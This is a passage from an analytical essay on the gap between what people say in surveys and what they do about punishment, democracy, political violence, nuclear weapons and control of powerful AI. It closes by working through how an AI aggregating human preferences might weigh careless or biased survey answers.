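| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

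Over half of the participants set the slider at 1% of humanity or higher, which is more than 80 million people. A quarter set it at 7% or higher, which is well over 500 million. They may not have thought about it in numbers of people, just as people asked about oil ponds seem not to have thought much about the number of birds.

The combined measure is much stricter than the question about hell alone. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Some people who agreed but didn't meet all three may have thought of hell as a deterrent. Many Christians and Muslims also believe that only God may condemn anyone, so those who agreed may have been affirming their faith rather than supporting the creation of hell. But religious loyalty can't explain the high rate in China, where most people are atheists or agnostics.

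### Careless answers and extreme answers

Althaus and Harris warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that translations may have changed the meaning, and that the samples were not representative. Paid respondents also have a reason to hurry. Some may have read the question about hell as asking only whether they strongly dislike evil people, and answered that they do.

Random clicking can't explain the results of 11% and 25%, because even if everyone had answered at random, the result would have been only about 4%. Three of the seven points on the agreement scale count as agreement, and one of the 11 durations is "forever", so the chance of passing both questions at random is 3/7 × 1/11. The slider hardly changes this, because 100 of its 101 whole-number settings are 1% or more.

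But careless people don't necessarily choose every option equally often. The table shows how often people with different habits would meet the combined measure.

| Habit | Agrees about hell | Chooses "forever" | Says at least 1% | Meets the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks everything at random | 43% | 9% | 99% | 4% |
| Agrees with every statement, picks the rest at random | 100% | 9% | 99% | 9% |
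| Always picks the middle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the last or highest option | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 12% of a sample had the last habit and nobody else wanted eternal punishment, the survey would still report 12%.

One quality check catches some of these people. Participants also said what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two percentages added up to more than 110%. Someone who pushed both sliders to the top would total 200% and be dropped, but someone who clicked the last button on every list and left both sliders at 30% would pass.

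When the researchers discussed the survey online, a reader pointed out a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers replied that the table included almost everyone who took part, and that a quarter of the Chinese participants who passed the checks said 10% or more. The reader answered that such a large drop suggested more careless answering in China than in the West, and that some careless answers had probably passed the checks.

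The researchers also pointed out that the share meeting the combined measure hardly changed when they included people who failed the attention checks. If those people had clicked at random, including them would have lowered the share. For example, if 20% of the people who passed met the measure, and twice as many people failed as passed, the overall share would fall to about 9%. For the share to stay the same, the people who failed must have met the measure far more often than chance. They may have answered sincerely and slipped up on a check, but a habit of picking extreme answers would produce the same result.

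The comparison between countries is even weaker. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample met the conditions for inclusion. The British and American figures for single questions come from the online panel Prolific, while those for the other four countries come from another panel, Positly. The choice of panel can matter a lot, since 39% of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those on Positly.

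People who wanted to create hell also scored somewhat higher on sadism (correlation 0.25) and on several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). We would expect these correlations if they meant what they said, but people who agree with whatever they read could also produce them. One reader suggested having a language model interview these participants and gently argue for less suffering to test how firmly they hold the view, which would probably tell us more than another attention check.

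### The reasons people give

People who sincerely want a severe punishment may be wrong about why they want it. The two most common reasons are deterrence (preventing future crimes) and desert (giving offenders what they deserve). Suppose a thief steals $1,000. If the police catch every thief, a fine of just over $1,000 makes stealing unprofitable, but if they catch one in ten, the fine has to be over $10,000 to deter theft. Someone who cares only about desert would set the same fine in both cases.

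In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson asked 351 Princeton students to sentence an embezzler who had sent the money either to underpaid factory workers or to a personal gambling account. The crime was described as either easy or hard to detect. Students punished the gambler more harshly (6.7 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.3), but the difficulty of detection had no significant effect on the sentence.

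The same students supported both aims, rating desert at 5.4 and deterrence at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also wanted the company to put more resources into preventing such crimes (5.5) than into catching this offender (4.2). Carlsmith and colleagues see a gap here between what people say and what they do. But a company can prevent embezzlement with better audits, so someone who wants prevention needn't want longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. The researchers also suggest that people may think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime, and about desert when they sentence one offender.

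In another experiment, Carlsmith and colleagues asked 138 students to sentence someone for dumping toxic waste and then gave them new information. When students learned that the dumping did more harm than it used to, the share who raised the sentence was 21 percentage points higher than when the harm was unchanged. Learning that the crime was becoming more common raised the share by 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

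In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) repeated the comparison with nationally representative samples. Among 133 people, the reasons they gave for their sentences did not correlate with how retributively they had sentenced. Another 125 people tended to rate laws based on deterrence as fair in the abstract, but often rejected the results of applying them. One policy in the paper's appendix would expel any pupil who broke a school's drug rules, whatever the drug. This is easier to approve of when picturing a dealer than when a school expels someone over a painkiller.

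Participants in these studies sentenced imaginary offenders, so the gap is between two kinds of stated preference, although the paper's subtitle contrasts words with actions. People seemed more interested in deterrence when they discussed principles than when they chose a sentence.

Some evidence suggests a similar gap when the punishment is real. In a 2014 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, people could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved unfairly. Sometimes the offender would never find out about the punishment, so it couldn't teach them anything, but people often paid for it anyway. How retributive people said they were did not predict how much of this hidden punishment they bought. If an AI wants to know whether Martin, who says evil people should suffer forever, hopes to deter murderers, it shouldn't rely on asking him for his reasons. It could learn more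 by asking whether he would still want hell to exist if nobody knew about it while they were alive.

### Whether suffering is enough

Someone who wants punishment for its own sake may still want more than pain, such as an apology. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, tested this with about 900 people in an online survey. How many people seemed to want suffering depended heavily on how they asked:

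| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What should be the most important aim of punishment? (free answer) | 12% mentioned suffering |
| Rank five aims of punishment | 24% put giving offenders what they deserve first |
| Do people who commit crimes deserve to suffer even if it does no good? (0 to 10) | 70% answered above 5 |

The third question resembles those about hell, because people only have to accept or reject the idea of suffering, not raise it themselves. An AI would conclude that most people are retributivists if it relied only on that question, but that few people think of suffering as the main point if it relied on the free answers.

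Before answering these questions, participants read about a rapist who served ten years in prison. A head injury had left him practically unable to reoffend, and his sentence would deter nobody else. He was very happy in prison in some versions and very unhappy in others. In half of the versions, he wrote apologies to his victim and asked to work for an organisation that helps abused women. Participants then rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

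Unhappiness raised the rating by about 0.6 points, but the apologies and the request to help raised it by about 1.2. People thought justice had been done more fully when the man was happy and sorry (6.3) than when he was miserable and unrepentant (5.6). Bauer and Poama note that the description of his change of heart was longer than that of his mood, which may have given it more weight. He also lost ten years of freedom in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if he had gone unpunished. Still, the results are some evidence that people who demand suffering would be partly satisfied by something else.

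People also support punishments that no offender could experience. In *Punishment after Life* (2024), a study of prison sentences longer than a human life, some students chose a sentence for a 50-year-old who had tried to murder two children. Every option would keep him in prison until he was at least 110. After reading that he was sorry, had a brain injury and had received an unfairly long sentence, they took about 6 years off their original choice, much as other students did when the years fell within his lifetime. Their revised sentences were still an average of 16 years above the minimum.

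In another experiment, 182 American adults voted on an imaginary ballot measure that would let judges order life sentences to run one after another. The instructions said that the offenders would never get parole either way, yet 73% voted for the measure. Telling people that it would cost taxpayers $10 million had no detectable effect, though in a state with 5 million taxpayers that is only $2 each. Some voters may have distrusted the promise of no parole. But if people support sentences that extend past an offender's death to show how bad his crime was, some who say evil people should suffer "forever" may also be using the length of the punishment to show how bad the evil is.

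### Paying to punish

Disapproval is harder to express when it costs money. In a 2004 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, one player divided some money with a second player, who had no say, while a third watched. The third player could pay to reduce the first player's earnings, and each point spent took away three. Almost two thirds of the third players punished those who kept more than half, although the punishers gained nothing by it.

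The psychologists Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough suspected that such games are designed in ways that encourage people to punish. For example, observers often decide in advance how they would respond to every possible split, and they have little else to do. In 2013 they ran an experiment without these features. Victims of unfairness still punished, but witnesses didn't, and felt more envy of the unfair player's gains than moral anger. In a second experiment, the researchers found signs that people who only imagine such unfairness overestimate how angry it would make them. If they are right, people sound more eager to punish on a stranger's behalf than they are.

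Jillian Jordan and colleagues disagree. In a 2016 study, they found that deciding in advance made no significant difference to how much observers punished, and that punishment was associated with anger rather than envy. But in five later experiments, Pedersen and colleagues found that people punished someone who had insulted them, punished less when the insult was to a friend, and rarely punished when it was to a stranger. Whether people punish for strangers may therefore depend on whether they think the experimenter is asking them to.

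People are also reluctant to punish strangers outside the laboratory. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors drop litter or block an escalator in Athens's main underground station, and in 300 trials only a small minority of passers-by objected. In a later field experiment in Germany with Bettina Rockenbach, people were no more likely to confront someone who dropped a lot of litter than someone who dropped a little. They seemed to fear retaliation more from the worse offender. Observers in the laboratory don't face this danger, so their punishments may overstate what people do in daily life. But the researchers didn't ask the passers-by beforehand what they would do, so these studies don't directly measure hypothetical bias.

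People may also be wrong about how much they will enjoy punishing. In a 2008 study, Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert let some players in a group game punish a member who had exploited the others. People expected punishing to make them feel better, but those who did it felt worse afterwards than players who never had the chance. The researchers suggest that punishing someone keeps you thinking about them. An AI that gave people the revenge they asked for might therefore not make them happier.

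### What jurors do

The death penalty is the most severe punishment for which we can compare opinions with real decisions. In recent years, a little over half of Americans have told Gallup they favour it for murder. But when Gallup offered life without parole as an alternative in 2019, 60% preferred that and 36% preferred the death penalty.

Juries can be more lenient or harsher than the public. In a 2015 poll, Colorado voters favored the death penalty by about two to one for James Holmes, who had killed 12 people in a cinema. The jury couldn't agree, so he got life in prison. That same year, fewer than one in five people in a Massachusetts poll wanted the death penalty for Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers, but the jury sentenced him to death.

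The rules for juries explain part of these differences. Courts keep people off capital juries if they would never vote for death, which makes a death sentence more likely, but most also require a unanimous vote, which makes it less likely. If each juror independently has a 90% chance of favouring death, all 12 will favour it only 28% of the time. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence that poll respondents don't, and prosecutors decide which cases reach a jury. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether real responsibility makes people kinder or crueller.

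A study from Tasmania avoids some of these problems by comparing the same people's opinions about one case and about sentencing in general. Kate Warner and colleagues asked jurors from 138 trials what sentence they would give the offender they had just convicted. More than half suggested a lighter sentence than the judge imposed, and 90% later said that the judge's sentence was appropriate. But many still thought that courts in general were too lenient on violent and sexual offenders, a harsher view than they took of the person they had watched for days. The judge didn't have to follow their suggestions, so this difference may come more from knowing the case than from real stakes.

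In 1977 David Wilson and Edward Donnerstein reported an experiment in which students were more likely to find someone guilty when they thought their verdict would affect a real person than when they knew the case was hypothetical. This suggests that real stakes don't always make people more merciful, although a guilty verdict is not the same as a severe sentence.

### When an AI does the punishing

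A person who asks an AI to punish someone might not have to pay, watch or fear revenge. Althaus and Harris point out that with a powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish could become as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The AI would ask what the person wants and act on the answer. The survey about hell may then be better evidence of what people would do than experiments in which punishing costs money.

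Those experiments probably understate how much people would punish for free. Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman found in 2006 that people buy more punishment when it is cheaper. An AI would also remove the fear of retaliation that seems to hold people back in public. But if Pedersen and colleagues are right, people who aren't victims don't much want to punish, even when it is cheap. None of the experiments involved anything worse than losing some money or hearing an insult, so they provide very little evidence about eternal pain.

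People may not be more careful about ordering extreme punishment when they know the AI would obey. A direct order raises the chance that the answer decides the outcome, which Brennan and Lomasky call *p*, to 1. This should restrain someone who would lose a lot by their own order. But someone who orders a hell for other people may lose nothing by it. Unless they care about those who would suffer there, knowing that the order will be carried out may give them no reason to change it.

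A jury's decision also requires jurors to agree. Suppose 20% of people sincerely want to create hell. If we picked 12 people at random and they decided independently, all 12 would want it about once in 244 million tries. If we gave one randomly chosen person sole control of the AI, that person would want it one time in five.

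## What people say about power, and what they do with it

If one person gained sole control of a very powerful AI, the outcome would depend on how they used it and whether anyone resisted. Few people will ever hold such power, but voters in a democracy can vote against politicians who break the rules. Nearly all Americans say they value democracy, so researchers have tested what voters would give up to protect it.

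### Voting against one's own side

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether this commitment shows in how people vote. They showed 1,691 Americans a series of contests between two imaginary candidates with randomly assigned parties, policies and backgrounds. In some contests, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as cutting polling stations in areas that support the other party or prosecuting journalists who won't reveal their sources.

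Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. Graham and Svolik conclude that only a little over 10% of Americans value democracy enough to abandon a candidate they otherwise prefer. This slightly understates the share, because half the voters already preferred the other candidate. About 23% of those who would have supported the candidate left, but only 13% did when the candidate belonged to their own party. Voters punished candidates more for underpaying taxes or having affairs than for undermining democracy.

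Graham and Svolik also estimated how much voters would give up for a democratic candidate. In a simple version of their model, a voter stays with an undemocratic candidate if

*a* × (the candidate's advantage on policy) > *d*

where *a* is how much the voter cares about the policy and *d* is how much they dislike the undemocratic position. The estimates imply that a typical voter would accept a candidate about half the policy scale further from their own views on taxes or schools to avoid an undemocratic one. But *d* was only about 80% as large as the value of sharing the voter's party, so party loyalty alone was enough to outweigh it.

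These voters may have been sincere when they praised democracy. Someone can think it is the best system and still care more about immigration or schools than about two unfairly drawn districts. The researchers deliberately chose modest violations, so we can't infer how people would vote if a candidate proposed to abolish elections. The gap between 85% and 13% comes from asking about a principle in one case and a trade-off in the other. It isn't hypothetical bias, because choices in imaginary contests are also stated preferences.

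A real election gave the results some support. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, Republican candidate Greg Gianforte assaulted a reporter. Most people had already voted by absentee ballot, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted on election day, after hearing the news. Relative to how each group had voted in 2016, Gianforte lost about 3.6 points among election-day voters, but he still won by 6. The figures imply a loss of about 8 points in precincts that had split evenly in 2016, and none in those that had voted about three quarters Republican.

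The loss was almost the same as the 3.5 points that undemocratic candidates lost in the most realistic hypothetical contests. But the match is partly luck, because the margin of error on that estimate ran from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. Voters may also have disliked the violence without thinking about press freedom. And because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell whether the people who said they would punish such a candidate were the ones who did.

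Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that in the 2022 elections, Republican candidates for statewide office who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election did roughly 2 to 3 points worse than other Republicans. Some of these candidates may simply have been weaker. A penalty of this size can decide a close race but not a safe one.

Some voters may not think they are sacrificing democracy. Suthan Krishnarajan found in 2023 that people judged the same behaviour to be more democratic when they agreed with the politician's policies. Graham and Svolik's participants had correctly identified most of the violations as undemocratic, but that was weeks earlier, when the violations weren't linked to any candidate. An AI that asked only about general principles would miss this change in judgement.

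### How surveys overstate extremism

Surveys can also make people look more dangerous than they are. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) note in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that earlier studies put support for such violence at 8% to 40%, with a median of 18.5%. When Westwood and colleagues described specific violent acts and allowed for inattentive respondents, the median fell to 2.9%.

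Much of the difference came from how researchers scored the answers. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, earlier surveys had no "I don't know" option, and four of the five possible answers counted as accepting violence. Someone who picked an answer at random would therefore appear to accept violence 80% of the time. Suppose that a fifth of respondents did this and that 2.9% of the rest really supported violence. The survey would report

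0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 2.9% ≈ 18%

which is almost the earlier median. In the survey about creating hell, by contrast, random answers would have met the combined measure only about 4% of the time. The same amount of carelessness can therefore ruin one survey and hardly affect another.

Vague wording can also inflate reported support for political violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State's IDEA, 2025) describes a poll in which 24% of Americans said violence is sometimes justified. A person could agree while thinking of a revolt against a dictator. When the political scientist Ryan Kennedy used an AI to ask follow-up questions, far fewer people endorsed political violence.

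Kalmoe and Mason, who produced some of the earlier estimates, reply that violent views still vary with the partisan context, so they reflect more than general aggressiveness. This is a reasonable defence of studying such views, but it doesn't show that the higher percentages were right. Even 2.9% of American adults would be more than 7 million people. Almost none of them will attack anyone, but a single assassin can do a lot of harm, and the surveys can't identify who that would be.

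More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026) reports that large majorities reject political violence but tend to overestimate how much the other side supports it. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that telling people their opponents' actual views reduced their own stated support for violence. Some people who state support may therefore sincerely want to be ready for an attack they wrongly expect.

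If a question has a right answer, researchers can pay people to give it and see whether their answers change. In a 2015 study, John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics. Small payments for correct answers more than halved the gap between the parties' answers. When participants could also earn money by saying they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%. In 2018, Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews found that people gave more partisan answers when a group vote determined their payment than when their own answer did, as the theory of expressive answers predicts.

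But Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found in 2021 that much of the partisan gap remained when they paid respondents for correct answers, which suggests that many partisans believe what they say. Payment may also lead some people to give the answer they expect the researchers to want. And researchers can't pay respondents for correct answers about whether violence is justified or who should rule.

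### What leaders should do, and what they did

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, asked Swiss business students what a responsible leader should do and then put some of them in charge. Each leader started with one follower and chose how to divide money in each round:

| Option | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Default | $2.00 | $1.40 |
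| Equal | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Selfish | $3.00 | $0.20 |

Beforehand, only 3.3% of the students said that a responsible leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. After five rounds, they gave some leaders two more followers. After ten rounds, they gave the same leaders an even more selfish option, which paid the leader $5.00 and left each of the three followers with $0.20.

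Leaders in both groups often did what they had said a leader shouldn't do. Among those who had not endorsed the selfish option, 53% of low-power leaders and 81% of high-power leaders chose a selfish option at least once in the last ten rounds. About 20% and 52%, respectively, did so at least half the time.

The students had said what a leader *should* do, not what they would do, and some may have known that they would take the money. The extra power also came with a bigger temptation. The original selfish option paid $1 more than the default, while the most selfish option paid $3 more, and most of the increase in selfish choices came after the researchers added it. The leaders may have become less principled as their power grew, or they may always have been willing to act selfishly for enough money.

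The students' answers were also almost useless for predicting who would be selfish, since 161 of the 168 leaders had rejected the selfish option. A personality test of honesty and an earlier game better predicted how selfishly leaders behaved at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of more power. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports a later study that linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

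In a separate experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 162 leaders each make a single choice, with one or three followers and three or four options. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used almost the same design with 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table gives the share of leaders who chose a selfish option, estimated by a model for the first study and calculated from raw counts for the second.

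| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more followers made leaders more selfish in the first study but not in the second. Having a fourth option made them more selfish in both, but this is hard to interpret because two of the four options were selfish, compared with one of the three. People choosing at random would therefore make a selfish choice 50% of the time instead of 33%. In the second study, the effect of the fourth option also stopped being significant when the researchers included 14 leaders whose sessions had been too small to keep them anonymous.

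Giurge and colleagues gave the leaders in their study a test of moral reasoning just before they made their choices, which may have made them behave better. If so, the effect of power on selfishness depends on what people have just been thinking about, and a forecast made in one setting may be wrong in another.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether power always makes people more selfish. Hoeft and Mill gave one player in a group the power to punish the others, and found that punishers often abused it for personal gain, however the rules were varied. But Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that feeling powerful made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves. Giurge and colleagues cite a study by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues in which the effect of power weakened when the other person was completely powerless. People may feel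 responsible for someone who can't resist at all, though this did not protect the followers in the Swiss experiment.

Real leaders face much stronger temptations. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that, since 2000, about a third of presidents who reached their term limit had tried to stay longer. These presidents had fought to get the job, whereas the students were made leaders at random, so the experiments may understate how hard people who seek power try to keep it. But a president who stays on may sincerely think the country needs them, while a student who takes $3 for themselves is unlikely to have that motive.

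### The power to destroy

Surveys suggest that many Americans would accept the use of nuclear weapons. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked survey participants about a plan to destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

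*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes a hypothetical war, started by Iran, in which the United States could invade or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Stanford News (2017) reports that 60% of respondents would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Support was about the same when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017), much as the number of birds hardly affected the answers in the study of oil ponds.

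Older people, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve of the strike, but approving of a strike is easier than ordering one. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* also points out that the military's top commanders gave no opinion in the scenario, whereas real experts would probably speak out against such an attack and might change some people's minds.

Polls about the bombing of Japan, unlike those about Iran, give the impression that Americans have turned against nuclear weapons. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a 2015 poll described by War on the Rocks, only 28.5% supported dropping both bombs, while 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration first. The later poll offered more alternatives, which explains part of the drop.

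The public doesn't make these decisions, so Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied people closer to those who do. He used records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior American officials and officers acted out imaginary crises. They were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists the reasons that Pauly found in the records:

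| Reason for holding back | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not be useful | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Not wanting to set a precedent | 1 |

The gap between the 60% approval in the Iran survey and the officials' restraint doesn't show that responsibility makes people more careful, because the officials knew their choices were hypothetical too. They also faced different enemies, some with nuclear weapons, while the Iran in the survey couldn't retaliate in kind. Ludvik adds that Pauly's article and its online appendix contain very little information about most of the scenarios. Restraint in a crisis over Poland, for example, would be unsurprising if the game never involved fighting between the superpowers. Ludvik also questions roughly a quarter of Pauly's judgments about which reasons the players were giving.

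Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s are a better comparison, and they were much less cautious than the officials. Nothing real was at stake for either group, so the difference probably comes from the officials' experience or from the kind of person who becomes an official. An AI that predicted a president's actions from a public survey might therefore be wrong even if every respondent had answered sincerely.

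During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to games the economist Thomas Schelling had designed a few months earlier. But players don't always hold back. The Republic of Agora (2024) carries a report on games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which teams used nuclear weapons in eight cases, seven of them after the Chinese team was losing the conventional war and gambled on a nuclear strike. The report warns that these results can't be used to estimate how likely nuclear use would be in a real war.

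There are too few real decisions to settle the matter. Harry Truman is the only leader who has ordered a nuclear attack, and he did so when no enemy could retaliate with one. American presidents have since fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, so fear of immediate retaliation is probably not the only restraint.

Suppose leaders have seriously considered a nuclear strike 20 times since 1945 and refused every time. Even if these decisions were independent, the chance of a strike each time could have been as high as 14%, since 20 refusals in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. We also could not have observed some of the worst outcomes, because a full-scale nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

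Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is weaker evidence about preferences than people often assume. His job was to report what the warning system showed, and he could not launch missiles himself. He reported the alarm as false, partly because a real American attack would probably have involved far more than the five missiles it showed. He later said he had been only about half sure that it was false. We can infer that an officer under extreme pressure could doubt a machine and act on that doubt, but not what he would have done if he had believed the warning, or what another officer would have done in his place.

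### Who should control powerful AI

Surveys about AI show more clearly whom people distrust than whom they would put in charge. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none that the government would regulate it effectively. Later that year Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. The median share who trusted the European Union was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

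In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. This result and the strong support for independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll suggest that people want outside checks on AI companies. But neither survey included a question about what respondents would do if they or their own party could control the AI. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that many people would relax their standards for their own side.

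There is almost no evidence of whether people would act on these answers, because the public has never had to choose who controls a very powerful AI. The nearest cases involve a few people inside companies. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview that no one person should be trusted with the technology and that the board's ability to fire him was important. The board fired him that November. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

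This doesn't show that Altman had been insincere. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees may have thought it was a mistake, though they also owned shares that could have lost much of their value. But anyone who had used the company's stated rules to predict who would win would have been wrong. Outside pressure may have worked better. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business.

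## How to weigh uncertain answers about irreversible outcomes

An AI that tries to learn what people want done about extinction, extreme punishment or great power will have little evidence besides their answers. Some of those answers will be careless or expressive, and some would be different a month later. The AI still has to decide how much each answer should change its estimate of what people want.

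### Noise and bias

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how high a priority preventing extinction should be. Each answer is the person's settled attitude plus some random error. The standard rule starts from the average and moves part of the way towards the answer:

estimate = average + *w* × (answer − average)

*w* = variance of true attitudes / (variance of true attitudes + variance of errors)

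Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. If attitudes average 40 with a variance of 100, and the errors have a variance of 300, *w* is 100/(100 + 300), or a quarter. The estimate for someone who answers 80 is then 40 + ¼ × 40 = 50. If they answer three times, with independent errors, and still average 80, the error variance falls to 100, *w* rises to a half and the estimate rises to 60. Researchers can find *w* by asking a sample of people twice. If attitudes haven't changed and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals *w*.

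The rule can't correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose everybody adds 20 points because a high number sounds responsible. The average is now 60 and our respondent says 100, so the estimate is 70 after one answer and 80 after three, both 20 points too high. The correlation between repeated answers doesn't change, so nothing in the survey reveals the bias.

To remove a shared bias, researchers need outside evidence, such as the real payments that economists use to correct stated values. But a correction that works for small payments may fail for larger stakes. In Holt and Laury's lotteries, only large real prizes made people more cautious, so researchers could not have used small prizes to predict how far off people's answers about imagined large prizes would be. They have no way to measure the same error in answers about extinction.

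Weighting people by their reliability also has a political drawback. Suppose half the respondents answer carefully (*w* = 0.8) and average 20, while the other half answer in a hurry (*w* = 0.2) and average 60. If the AI uses these weights to move each answer towards the overall average of 40, that average falls to 34, because the hurried half loses influence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that unequal weights break the democratic norm of treating voters alike. The AI could avoid the shift in this example by moving each answer towards the average of that person's own half, but then someone has to choose the groups.

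### Why rare attitudes are fragile

With a yes-or-no question, errors in the two directions don't cancel out if the attitude is rare. StatsChat's *Measurement error and rare events* (2012) gives the example of asking people whether aliens have ever abducted them, a question almost everyone could get wrong by saying yes and hardly anyone by saying no. In an American survey described in StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013), 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy (0.8%) also reported being virgins at the time.

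Epidemiologists have the same problem with tests for rare diseases, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain their usual correction:

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

where *d* is the share of true cases that the test detects and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly counts. Suppose 12% of a sample endorses eternal punishment and the survey detects 80% of the people who really want it. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values of *d* and *f* for such a question.

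| Others wrongly counted (*f*) | True share | Chance that an endorser means it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 4% | 10.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 19% |
| 12% | 0% | 0% |

If the survey wrongly counts 10% of the others instead of 4%, the true share falls by almost three quarters, even though the observed share is still 12%. With these inputs, the error rate can't be above 12%, because the survey would then have recorded more than 12%, but any lower rate remains possible.

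Doctors can check a quick test against a better one, which isn't possible for a survey about hell, but even doctors often know *f* only roughly. In an East African study, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of pregnant women. Edwards and colleagues correct this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero or nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the study that validated the test, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

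Error rates also vary a lot between questions. When researchers compared survey answers with voting records in the 1970s and 1980s, they found that 20% to 30% of non-voters had claimed to vote, according to Ansolabehere and Hersh's *Validation: What Big Data Reveal About Survey Misreporting and the Real Electorate* (2012). Even a tiny error rate can produce misleading results about a small group. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in 1,000 ticks the non-citizen box by mistake. About 19 citizens would be counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, the survey would show about 13 non-citizen voters even if no non-citizen voted.

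Some researchers think that misreported citizenship explains an earlier estimate of non-citizen voting in American elections. In the survey behind the estimate, 105 people said in 2012 that they were not citizens, but 20 of them had said in 2010 that they were. None of the 85 who gave the same answer both times had a confirmed vote in 2010. The researchers who made the estimate stand by it, but comparing the two interviews at least identified the people whose answers needed checking.

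### Twelve people who want hell

The damage from these errors depends on how the AI combines people's answers. Suppose Martin and 11 others want it to spend all its spare computing power on punishing evil people forever, and 88 people want it to spend none. The last column shows what would happen if the AI somehow learned that only three of the 12 meant it.

| Rule | With 12 supporters | With 3 |
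|---|---|---|
| Average the answers | 12% of the power goes to hell | 3% |
| Take the median, or a majority vote | None | None |
| Let one randomly chosen person decide | 12% chance that all of it does | 3% chance |
| Give each group its share to use as it likes | 12% | 3% |
| Let the groups bargain | Depends on offers and threats | Depends on offers and threats |
| Let a large enough group block its worst options | None | None |

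Averaging, drawing a person at random and dividing the power all produce the same expected amount of hell, and survey errors directly change that amount. If nine careless clicks are counted as nine more supporters, they account for three quarters of the expected hell. Majority votes and vetoes give the same result in both columns.

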